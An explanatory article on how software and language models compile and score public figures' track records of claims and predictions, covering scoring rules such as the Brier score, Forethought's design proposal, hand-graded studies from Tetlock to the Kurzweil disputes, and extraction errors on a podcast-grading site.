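# Automated scoring of public figures' track records and how such systems fail

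## What an automated track record is and how it is produced

An automated track record is a list of a named person's public claims, compiled by software, with a verdict on each claim and usually an overall score. A claim is a statement that someone could check, such as "unemployment fell last year" or "this company will go bankrupt". Journalists and researchers have long kept such lists by hand, for a few people at a time. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, can now do most of the reading and judging, so a single programmer can grade the claims in years of podcast episodes.

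### From a remark to a score

*All-In* is an American podcast on which a group of investors discuss technology, markets and politics. In September 2023 a speaker on the show cited other people's estimate of a 74% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in the third or fourth quarter of 2024, saying "people think there will be a rate cut." Two years later, a website that automatically grades the show's predictions listed this one as right, after a six-stage process.

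The software first transcribes the audio and identifies who is speaking. A language model then extracts the sentences that look like claims and rewrites each so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding context. Here the rewritten claim was that the Federal Reserve would make at least one cut by some time in the second half of 2024. The rewrite left out the 74% and the "people" whose opinion it was.

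Then a person or model has to decide what would make the claim true. The rewritten claim predicted a cut *by* the second half of 2024, but the explanation under the verdict was based on whether there was a cut *in* the second half. If the only cut had come in March, the prediction would have been right on the first reading and wrong on the second. The difference didn't affect the verdict in this case.

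Resolution is the step where a human or machine judge looks at the facts and gives a verdict. In this case the facts were unusually clear. On 18 September 2024 the central bank lowered its target range by half a percentage point, to between 4.75% and 5%, according to the text of the decision in Newsday. Eleven members voted for the cut, and the only dissenter the Federal Reserve (2024) lists, Michelle Bowman, wanted a smaller one. Aggregation then combines the verdict with the speaker's others into a number, such as the share of predictions that came true. Publication puts that number next to the speaker's name, ideally with the quotation and the reasoning underneath.

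The verdict is still open to an objection. If the speaker was only reporting the odds, the remark was a factual claim rather than a prediction. Its accuracy would then depend on whether forecasters or traders put the odds at 74% in September 2023, regardless of what the Federal Reserve did a year later.

### Factual claims, predictions and promises

Sorting the claims matters because each kind has its own test. *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, gives the tests in their simplest form. A factual claim should agree with primary sources, meaning original records rather than accounts of them. A prediction should agree with what happened afterwards, and a promise should be kept within a reasonable time.

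A judge can often check a factual claim on the day someone makes it but has to wait to score a prediction, so a record of predictions is always incomplete. *Podcast Predictions Retrospective* (2026), a small website, matches predictions from podcasts to contracts on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on whether stated events will happen, and scores each prediction by how its contract settles. Of its 33 predictions, 15 had settled by late May 2026, ten of them in the speaker's favour, for a hit rate of 67%. Once the other 18 settle, the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 85%.

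For this reason most systems need more verdicts than right and wrong, such as "not yet known". Sheydin's *FactTracker* describes a product that marks each claim as pending until its deadline, then checks it, and uses a separate label for claims that nobody can resolve. Conditional predictions often get a label like this. On the night of the 2020 US election, a speaker on *All-In* said that if the Republicans kept the Senate or the presidency, they would make Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, the poster child for censorship by technology companies. They kept neither, so nobody could test the prediction. The automated judge, whose verdicts appear on the page for *Election Night Special featuring Phil Hellmuth, Bill Gurley, Brad Gerstner & more!* (2025), marked the claim ambiguous, which seems fair.

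Promises and predictions both concern the future, but a promise is about something the speaker has at least some power to bring about. In November 2025 a host of *All-In* told listeners that the show's YouTube channel would carry videos of the hosts playing poker with professionals. The grading software classified this as a prediction. If the videos appear, the host will have shown that he does what he announces, but not that he has foresight. An unfulfilled promise is harder to grade. A politician who promises a law and loses the vote has in one sense broken the promise, even after doing everything possible to keep it, and a judge needs a rule for such cases before the vote takes place.

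### Probabilities and the Brier score

A hit rate gives the same credit for a hesitant guess as for a near-certainty. When people attach probabilities to their predictions, they can be scored on finer measures such as calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of the predicted events. About 70% of the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts, because a single 70% forecast that fails may still have been sensible.

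The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The score for a record is the average over all its forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who answers "50%" to everything scores exactly 0.25. The remark about the Federal Reserve, taken as a forecast of 74%, scores about 0.07 and would have scored 0.55 had there been no cut.

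Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so stating one's actual belief gives the lowest expected score. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, and would do better to exaggerate.

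Even a score from a proper rule is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. That depends partly on the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. If sitting members of some parliament win nine re-election contests in ten, a commentator who says "90%" for every one of them will be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.09, without knowing anything about any candidate. On questions that split evenly, a commentator who says "50%" every time will score 0.25. Comparing two people's scores therefore means little if one of them talks about safe seats and the other about wars. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but neither distinguishes one contest from another. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives its language models a prompt that lists two ingredients of a good Brier score: calibration, and higher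 probabilities for events that occur than for events that do not.

A market price can be a stricter baseline than the base rate because it already reflects much of what informed people know. The speakers in *Podcast Predictions Retrospective* had been right in two out of three settled cases, but the prices of the matching one-dollar contracts had moved against them by an average of 4.9 cents since the episodes came out. With so few predictions, this could easily be noise, but the hit rate alone gives no reason to think the speakers knew more than the traders.

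Brier scores require a probability for each forecast, and people on podcasts seldom give one. To compute the scores, a system has to use inferred probabilities, which are numbers that a reader assigns to forecasts made in words. Alternatively, it can count the forecasts that came true, but this ignores how confident the speaker was in each one.

### Forethought's design for "reliability tracking"

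Forethought's December 2025 sketch gives the fullest account of why and how to build such a system. It argues that public life rewards confidence and provocation more than accuracy. A pundit whose bold prediction turns out wrong faces no penalty and makes another. Politicians promise the impossible because they expect voters to forget, and chief executives can exaggerate what their AI does because the hype will have faded before anyone holds them to it. Visible track records might restore the feedback loop that should keep these people honest.

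*tracking expert influential predictions about ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a narrower version of the complaint: vague predictions pay, and people who stick their necks out suffer for it. It proposes a site where readers could submit predictions from interviews and podcasts for moderators to add to an expert's record, whether or not the expert ever joined a forecasting platform. Forethought wants to automate far more of the work. The user would see a browser widget with health warnings for unreliable speakers. Behind it, software would go through four steps:

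1. Compile a database of the person's past public statements.
2. Draw a sample of specific claims from it, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises.
3. Have a language model score each claim by the test for its kind.
4. Combine the scores into a rating for each kind of claim, and let users inspect the method and adjust it.

Rating each kind separately makes sense because the kinds differ so much. Forethought also imagines the software finding patterns by subject, so a reader might learn that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another.

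Forethought estimates that an automated track record would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars per person. It reasons that checking one claim might take a few thousand tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill for the use of their models, and that a meaningful record might hold anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. The same piece assumes a price of one to ten cents per thousand tokens of output from a high-quality model. At that price, checking 500 claims at 2,000 tokens each would cost $10 to $100, so a bill of a few cents implies much cheaper models or much shallower checks. Checking 10,000 claims would cost $200 to $2,000, and for people who talk that much Forethought suggests scoring only a sample. Either way, the cost is too high for one curious reader but very low for a publisher with thousands of readers.

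Forethought considers the system more or less feasible with the models of late 2025. It expects errors, but thinks developers could very likely make them small enough to leave a meaningful signal. This is a judgment, since the sketch mentions early prototypes but gives no error rates for them. Forethought also offers a tentative answer to each design problem it raises. It suggests averaging over the plausible readings of vague claims, and countering people who game the score with extra measures of who says interesting things and who deletes old posts. On controversial subjects, users could choose which sources to trust, or the software could label the matter as controversial. Letting users choose has a drawback that Forethought does not discuss at length. Two readers who chose different sources could see different records for the same politician, which would leave them still arguing about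 whom to believe.

Forethought worries more about the social problems. People have to care enough about the ratings to use them, and they have to trust them. Everyone who scores badly has a motive to discredit the ratings or even launch a rival tool, so Forethought thinks outsiders must be able to audit the method. Lawsuits are also a risk. Because most people will never look for a reliability score, Forethought suggests building such tools into platforms people already use, or starting with customers who have money at stake, such as finance companies that trade on what firms say.

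Forethought's largest hope is that easy checking might move a society from frequent lying towards rare lying, even if readers don't study the scores closely. It compares honesty to corruption. Lying is unremarkable and does the liar little harm where it is common, but a suspected lie is worth investigating where lying is rare. Easy checking might start the shift because people will mislead others less if they expect to look bad for it. The step from easy checking to better behaviour is the weakest in the argument. It requires audiences to notice the scores, speakers to care about them, and greater accuracy to be the easiest way to get a better score.

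### Where the stages can fail

Collection fails when the archive is incomplete or the software can't identify the speaker. On the *Election Night Special* page, several of the rewritten claims begin with a letter instead of the speaker's name ("E predicts"). Extraction can mistake banter for a claim. On the page for *Scarlett Johansson vs OpenAI, Nvidia's trillion-dollar problem, the "vibecession"* (2025), the software treated an apparent joke that Johansson would end up owning more of OpenAI than its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a forecast about equity, and marked it wrong because neither of them held any. Interpretation can turn a loose remark into a firm prediction. One host said on election night that the next week "could be incredibly violent", and the judge marked him wrong because it was not. Resolution can fail even for carefully written questions. FutureSearch, a company that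 builds AI forecasting tools, notes that the forecasting platform Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions for ambiguity or other problems.

The choice of what to score can skew a record before judging starts. A host who said twice in one night that Joe Biden would win received two verdicts of "right" for one prediction. The overall score also depends on conventions that few readers will look up. The State of AI Report, an annual survey that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48% if partial hits get no credit and 57% if they get half. Publishing even an accurate score can do harm because, as *tracking expert influential predictions about ai* warns, someone could build up a good record, use it to sway opinion, and then make a bad prediction at the worst possible moment.

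## What track records scored by hand have found

People graded public forecasts by hand long before language models could help, and their results are the baseline for any automated system. Some asked experts fixed questions and waited for the outcomes. Others searched old columns, broadcasts and books for predictions, which took more work and left more to the grader's judgment.

### Experts answering set questions

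The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest project, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years, he asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic outcomes. A typical question offered three possibilities, such as an economy growing faster, slower or at about the same rate. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, summarizes the the project as 284 experts making 82,361 forecasts, or about 290 each. The experts' predictions and probabilities were recorded from the start, so nobody had to work out afterwards what an expert had predicted or how confidently.

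The experts did badly. Reason's *Study Finds Liberal Pundits More Accurate Than Conservatives* reports that the optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Always giving 65% to events that happen 15% of the time results in a Brier score of 0.38. Spreading the probability evenly over three outcomes, which is roughly what Tetlock's dart-throwing chimpanzee would do, scores 0.16 on the same events.

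Donaldson and colleagues list several of Tetlock's other findings. Simple extrapolation from past trends usually beat the experts, who predicted too much change. People with extreme views did worse than moderates. Education and popularity made experts more confident but no more accurate, so an audience can't use fame or confidence in place of a track record.

The better forecasters had a different style of thinking from the worse ones. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehogs" and "foxes", terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere and dismiss evidence against it, while foxes weigh competing views and doubt their own. Foxes were more accurate in virtually all fields and periods.

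### Pundits and stock-market commentators

People on television choose the subject and wording of their predictions, unlike Tetlock's experts, who answered a researcher's questions. Hamilton College's *Pundits as accurate as coin toss according to study* describes how, in 2011, five students led by the public policy professor P. Gary Wyckoff tried to grade predictions of that kind. Their 56 candidates were 22 widely read newspaper columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the main Sunday talk shows, with two people in both groups. The students picked candidates at random, replaced anyone with fewer than five testable predictions, and ended up with 26 people.

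For each pundit, the students read 20 randomly chosen columns, or up to 20 television appearances, from September 2007 to December 2008. They found 472 predictions, according to the executive summary quoted by Blackman (2011) in *Study*. Two students coded each pundit separately and then agreed on a final list. They used a dictionary of predictive words to place each remark on a scale from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will happen), with 3 for a hedge.

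The students gave a prediction one point if it leaned the right way, minus one if it leaned the wrong way, and zero if it was a hedge. They then divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman of the New York Times had 15 right, 1 wrong and 1 hedged, which gives (15 − 1)/17 × 10 = 8.2, the best score in the study. The columnist Cal Thomas had 1 right and 14 wrong, for a score of −8.7.

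Six of the 26 pundits did significantly better than a coin flip, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 did neither. Several of the 16 had made so few predictions that the test could hardly have detected any skill. Someone with six predictions would have needed to get all six right. The results therefore don't establish the college's announced claim that anyone could match most of the pundits by flipping a coin. Donaldson and colleagues admit that they lack the data to classify the pundits with few predictions, but still conclude that pundits are no better than a coin.

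Small choices also affected who ended up in which group. The abstract lists the columnist Kathleen Parker among the six best, but she had four right out of six, which a fair coin produces 23% of the time. By the paper's own figures, the sixth name should be Hank Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, with 16 right out of 22. The broadcaster Sam Donaldson, with 7 right, 9 wrong and 9 hedged, counts as significantly worse than a coin only if the hedges are treated as failures. Without them his record is 7 out of 16, which a fair coin could easily produce.

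The period also favoured one side, because Democrats won the 2008 elections and people who had supported them scored well. Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend of the losing candidate John McCain, got 27 of 41 predictions wrong, partly because he predicted a McCain win repeatedly in different words. Liberals still scored higher when the students removed every prediction about the November election, but the students declined to generalise beyond those 16 months. They also noticed that many of the correct predictions were easy. One of Maureen Dowd's was that the United States would have "a huge number of troops in Iraq for a long time."

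CXO Advisory, an American investment research firm, collected far more forecasts by keeping to one subject. Between 2005 and 2012 it gathered about 6,600 public forecasts of the US stock market by 68 commentators, and judged about 47% of them correct. Market forecasts are easier to grade because a share index shows what happened, but the grader still has to choose the period over which to judge a remark such as "stocks look expensive".

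### Futurists

Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether anyone could make accurate predictions decades ahead, because the answer affects how much weight to give today's long-range forecasts about AI. He commissioned the research firm Arb to grade the nonfiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

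Arb scored predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, giving 2 points if a prediction was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong (Spicer, *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*). Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either." In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky judges that Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, with unimpressive hits, and that Clarke's hit rate was similar to Asimov's but his correct predictions were less striking. Karnofsky concedes that no clear benchmark separates a "fine" record from a bad one, and that readers have to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were.

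The programmer Dan Luu looked at a similar question in *Futurist predictions* (2022) and came to a much harsher view. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that the choice wouldn't depend on who had turned out to be right. Among those who had made enough concrete predictions to score, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Others, such as John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

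Luu also included some people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got 4.5 out of 9 on predictions that mostly looked five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, which Luu attributes largely to Caplan taking the safe side when other people made rash claims. Luu chose these people from memory and says this could bias the comparison. Still, the pattern resembles the one Tetlock found. The worst forecasters applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood, while most of the better ones knew their field in detail and examined their own mistakes.

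Luu has three main objections to Karnofsky's reading of Arb's results. Karnofsky left both the ambiguous predictions and the near misses out of the calculation, whereas Luu would leave out only the ambiguous ones and count the near misses as misses. Arb also gave full marks to statements that Luu wouldn't count as predictions, such as Asimov's remark that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which nothing could prove wrong. Finally, Luu thinks the hit rates can't be compared with those of people who make precise predictions, because Arb itself found most of the predictions very vague.

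These are good objections, and they lower the scores of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. But even after counting near misses as failures, Luu found that the three writers did much better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list. Luu's grades also have the weakness of being one person's judgments. Arb reviewed its graders' answers and offered a bounty for finding mistakes.

### The gradings of Ray Kurzweil

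Kurzweil, who bases forecasts on exponential growth in computing, often gets credit for being right 86% of the time, a figure that comes from his own scoring. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) reviews 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and marks 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Luu's figure is 7%, or 4 out of 59 predictions. Luu's 2026 post *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* describes these 59 as the exact predictions behind the 86%, but the two lists differ. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86%. That list draws on more than one book, and over half of its entries are about 2019 rather than 2009.

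Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied predictions about AI, recruited volunteers online for a third assessment. He split the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people offered to help, and about half followed through. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) describes a second round of grading, which covered 105 statements.

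| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | about half right |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | more than half strongly wrong |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 for various years up to 2019 | 7% right |

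Part of the gap between 86% and 7% therefore comes from the choice of predictions. Armstrong used volunteers both times, and they rated the forecasts for 2009 far more accurate than those for 2019. A grader who scores both sets will get a lower result than one who scores only the 2009 forecasts, however strict either grader is.

Graders also disagree about whether the same prediction came true. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would come in sizes from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He calls this "essentially correct" in his essay, citing e-readers and music players not much larger than a credit card. Luu marks it wrong because only the book-sized computers existed and the sentence joins the sizes with "and".

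Scorers also disagree about how common a technology must be for a prediction about it to count as true. Kurzweil predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and counts this as true because a few such devices were on sale or in military use. He points out that he did not predict they would be common. Luu rejects the similar entry about displays in eyeglasses because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. Luu's argument is stronger, because a prediction read so generously that it was true when written does not predict anything. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) makes the same objection to a claim from 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If that meant only that people would carry small devices, much of the audience already did.

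Forecasters who grade their own predictions can interpret ordinary words very loosely. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct partly on the evidence of a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. Kurzweil also counted the printer on the desk to show that people typically had about a dozen computers on and around their bodies.

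Kurzweil also gives full credit to predictions that were only a few years late, arguing that critics had expected them to take decades or never happen. This accounts for little of the gap, since his score would still be 78% without credit for the 12 late predictions.

Scorers choose how many predictions to count. IEEE Spectrum reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 in the book and called 102 of them correct or essentially correct. By October the count for the same book had risen to 147. Splitting a sentence that is half true and half false turns one failure into a hit and a miss. It also produces more easy hits. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told volunteers not to penalise a statement for being trivial, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

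The same verdicts can produce different scores depending on how they are combined. Karnofsky concluded from Armstrong's data that 12% of the predictions for 2019 were true. Luu points out that this is the share of all votes that were "true", and that volunteers chose which statements to skip, so statements with more votes counted for more. Luu instead averaged the votes on each statement, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true".

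But averaging pushes disputed statements towards the middle of the scale. If five volunteers vote "true" and two vote "false", the average is 2.1, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also puts only 32 statements at or above 4.5, the "false" end of the scale, even though more than half of the verdicts were strongly negative. Luu's 3% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of predictions that came true.

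For the 2009 predictions, the volunteers' estimate of about half is the most believable, because they had no stake in the answer. It is still rough, since by Luu's count the 172 statements received 506 ratings, or about three each, and Armstrong supplied roughly a third of those ratings.

### A forecaster who publishes the rules

The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, but its rules leave less room for generous grading. Each autumn's predictions specify an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The authors don't edit the wording afterwards, and they publish a one-line reason for every verdict. Their hit rate is 48% across 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with no credit for partial hits.

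A partial hit is a forecast that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of the event. The authors tell readers to treat these verdicts with suspicion, as the score depends on how they are counted. In the latest results, the ten forecasts from 2025 included two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the score is 20% if partial hits count as zero and 45% if they count as half. Over the whole record, leaving out partial hits, as Karnofsky did with Arb's middle category, would raise the score from 48% to 59%.

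Unlike Kurzweil, the authors give no credit for predictions that come true late. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. They also marked as a miss their prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. Under Kurzweil's convention, both could have counted as "essentially correct".

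The authors reject a coin flip as the benchmark because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. But they don't publish a base rate or a probability for each forecast, so a reader can't tell how much skill a 48% hit rate shows. Their breakdown by subject is more informative, though it covers a small number of forecasts. In the forecasts from 2018 to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on what companies would do, 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics.

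### Set questions and the cost of searching

Track records are much easier to score when the questions are written first. Tetlock wrote his first and collected about 290 forecasts per expert, all with probabilities, which is enough to measure calibration. The Hamilton students read hundreds of columns and transcripts and found about 18 predictions per pundit, without probabilities. Before they could check whether a prediction had come true, they had to decide what counted as a prediction, how firm it was and whether it could be tested.

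Labour limited the other projects too. Arb needed about eight person-weeks to grade three writers, and Spicer notes that collecting the data took five of those weeks. Luu graded only the first part of Kaku's book. Armstrong depended on volunteers, many of whom dropped out or rated only some of the statements. The State of AI Report avoids most of this work by making about ten predictions a year and writing each one so that it can be checked.

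However, set questions only work with people who agree to answer them, and a pundit with a large audience has little reason to agree. To score such people, someone has to find the predictions in what they have already said, which is the most laborious part of the work.

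## Collecting speech and extracting claims from it

Software can now do much of the searching that limited the projects run by hand. It gathers recordings, transcribes them, identifies each speaker, picks out checkable sentences, rewrites them and removes duplicates. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake usually reaches the judge as if the speaker had said it.

### From a recording to a named speaker

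Podcasts are easy to gather in bulk because most shows publish their episodes through public, machine-readable feeds. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024) describes more than 1.1 million transcripts, covering most of the English-language podcasts available through such feeds in May and June 2020. Only about a third of the episodes have speaker turns, which mark where one voice stops and another starts. The text alone is enough to study what podcasts discuss, but scoring a person's track record also requires knowing who was talking.

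Every recording also needs a date, because a phrase like "next year" can't be interpreted without one. The publication date can be later than the date of the conversation. In an episode of *All-In* published on 27 October 2023, a host discussed what would happen "if they do go in", meaning if Israel invaded Gaza. *E151* (2025), the automated grading site's page for that episode, gives the same day as the start of the invasion. The hosts had evidently recorded the conversation earlier, but the page doesn't show how much earlier. A grader can't distinguish a forecast made a week before an event from an easier one made an hour before if both carry the publication date.

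The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a rate of about 2.6% for OpenAI's Whisper on clear recordings of people reading books aloud, and a 2020 figure of 18.1% for a collection of podcasts. A 20-word sentence would contain half an error on average at the lower rate and between three and four at the higher one. The podcast figure predates Whisper, so it probably overstates the errors in a transcript made today.

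Some transcription errors matter much more than others. The transcript quoted on the *E151* page has "GPS" where the speaker almost certainly said "GPs", the general partners who run venture capital funds, and "for X" where he meant "4X", or fourfold. A language model can correct both from context. It is much less likely to detect a missing "not", or "fifty" in place of "fifteen", because the sentence still makes sense. Speech recognition software attaches a confidence level to its output, but Chun and colleagues warn that low confidence does not reliably indicate an error.

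To identify speakers, diarization first divides the recording into turns by voice, and a second program then compares each voice with samples from known people. Interruptions and overlapping speech make both steps harder. One quotation on the *E151* page continues through an interruption, with the letters "H" and "D" where the speakers' names should be. Crediting a prediction to the wrong person makes two track records inaccurate, since one gains a claim and the other loses it. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

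### From a sentence to a data record

The simplest programs for finding claims look at one sentence at a time, which suits newspapers better than conversation. If a host asks "So we're heading for a recession?" and the guest answers "No question", neither sentence contains a usable claim by itself. A program has to combine them and attribute the claim to the guest.

Chun and colleagues tested whether context helps with a related task, telling true claims from false ones, using MAD2, a set of 1,000 artificial two-person dialogues. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. The model scored 0.68 when it saw only the 15 seconds before a claim and 0.71 when it saw the whole dialogue. Shuffling the other turns lowered the second score by about 0.01. These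 differences are small and come from scripted conversations, but they suggest that a program should read more than the sentence it is assessing.

The next step is to rewrite the sentence so that it can stand alone. In September 2025 Chamath Palihapitiya, one of the hosts of *All-In*, said that "our groundbreaking in Michigan will be in July of next year", and that the factory would be online two years later. On the grading site's page for the episode, *Inside the White House Tech Dinner, Weak Jobs Report, Tariffs Court Challenge* (2025), the rewritten claim is that a battery factory will break ground in July 2026 and start commercial operations by July 2028. This rewrite is good because a judge in 2028 will know what to look for.

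Leaving context out of an extracted claim can reverse the verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a hypothetical podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes rules for AI or healthcare and call the claim false.

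The instructions given to the model affect how much of a speaker's meaning is preserved. Jonny Spicer, who works on forecasting at Sage, posted a prompt for extracting predictions about AI. It instructs the model to write clear, declarative statements and to choose a reasonable year if the text gives none. The model may return only the prediction and the year, and output that includes a confidence level is invalid. A statement that something will "probably" happen "before too long" could therefore be recorded as a firm forecast for 2028.

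A second prompt from jonnyspicer has the model search the text again for predictions it missed, including conditional ones of the form "if X happens, then Y will follow". But the required output still has no field for the condition, the speaker's confidence or the original quotation, so a condition is recorded only if the model writes it into the prediction itself.

Finally, the software has to merge duplicates. On the *E151* page, a host's remark that many venture capital firms would shut down or become "zombie funds" appears as two predictions. The quotation under the second is the end of the quotation under the first.

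The table shows what the grading site stored for one sentence by another host, David Sacks. The CBO (Congressional Budget Office) makes budget projections for the US Congress.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Episode (title shortened here) | *Inside the White House Tech Dinner* |
| Published | 7 September 2025 |
| Speaker | Sacks |
| Position in recording | 32 minutes 35 seconds |
| Topics | Politics, economy |
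| Quotation (shortened here) | "the CBO has now increased their projection … to 4 trillion over the next decade" |
| Rewritten claim (paraphrased here) | According to the CBO, the tariffs in place in 2025 will raise about $4 trillion over ten years |
| Verdict | Inconclusive (too early) |

The page also gives the judge's reasoning and a link to the video. The quotation and its position in the recording are the most useful fields for a reader who doubts the verdict, because they let the reader find the passage and listen to it. Chun and colleagues recommend attaching a clip of three to ten seconds to each explanation, so that people can hear the tone of voice.

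### How a remark becomes a different claim

The record above is well organised but misclassifies what Sacks said. He made a factual claim about the CBO's projection that anyone could have checked that day, but the software filed it as his own prediction about tariff revenue, which nobody can judge until the mid-2030s. The judge noted that the quotation describes someone else's projection but still treated it as a forecast.

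This error especially affects journalists because they report other people's expectations as part of their job. Tamara Keith, a correspondent for the American broadcaster NPR, said in May 2026 that observers expected China to announce purchases of American aircraft and farm products during a visit by President Trump. *Podcast Predictions Retrospective* credits Keith with two correct predictions and a hit rate of 100%. The extracted text even includes Keith's warning that such announcements often amount to less than they seem.

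Irony is hard to recognise in a transcript because it depends largely on pitch and timing. Chun and colleagues cite research in which people who couldn't hear the speaker often took sarcasm literally. The grading software may have done the same when it marked the joke about Scarlett Johansson's stake in OpenAI as wrong. Models that process the sound directly could do better. Chun and colleagues also cite a study of political debates in which adding acoustic features improved the detection of claims worth checking.

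The software can also record hypothetical examples and questions as forecasts. On *E151*, David Friedberg said "let's say something goes from 2% chance to 8% chance" to illustrate how a risk can grow. The software recorded this as an estimate of how much the risk of nuclear weapons use had risen. In the same episode, Palihapitiya asked the other hosts whether start-ups might need a hard reset of their valuations, adding "I don't know. I'm just putting that out there." The software recorded this as a prediction that a substantial reset would happen, and the judge marked it right.

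If a system drops the condition from a forecast, it can score the speaker on situations the forecast didn't cover. Someone who says that house prices will fall "if rates stay high" has made no forecast for a year in which rates drop, but without the condition, the system will count rising prices in that year as a failure. On an ice hockey podcast, Paul Bissonnette said that Montreal would beat Buffalo if Montreal took a 3–1 lead in the series. *Podcast Predictions Retrospective* matched this to a contract on who would win the series, regardless of whether Montreal ever led 3–1, and marked the forecast correct when Montreal won.

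Many rewrites are more definite than the original statements. One host said in 2021 that *All-In* "could be at 10 million people" a week. In the rewrite on *E38* (2025), the audience grows to that size. On *E151*, Palihapitiya estimated that the market price of the payments company Stripe "may be 25 to 30 billion now". The software turned this into a forecast of the next large sale of Stripe shares, and the judge marked it wrong because that sale valued the company at $65 billion.

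An invented deadline can cause a prediction to be marked right as easily as wrong. Sacks said in September 2025 that the Supreme Court was unlikely to force a change in tariff policy. The rewrite added a deadline of 14 October, the date a lower court's order was due to expire. The Supreme Court had not ruled by then, so the judge marked the prediction right.

In the same episode, Palihapitiya estimated that tariffs would bring in close to half a trillion dollars, then explained that this was a yearly rate. The software stored the explanation as a separate prediction of $50 billion a month, a figure that doesn't appear in the quotation. Half a trillion a year is about $42 billion a month. The separate prediction also equates $50 billion a month with $400 billion over twelve months, when the correct total is $600 billion. The judge marked the separate prediction wrong and left the original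 estimate open.

These cases come from a handful of episodes, too few to estimate how common the errors are. They show that the errors can help or hurt a speaker. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out for each person, since someone who thinks aloud and asks many questions gives the software more chances to extract predictions the person never made.

### The Sage test

Spicer tested how well a language model could reproduce Arb's assessment of Isaac Asimov's predictions. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions about technology in an article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*, and OpenAI's o1 model found 15. When Spicer used a model to match the two lists, 10 of Arb's 14 predictions had a counterpart, and the model gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb did.

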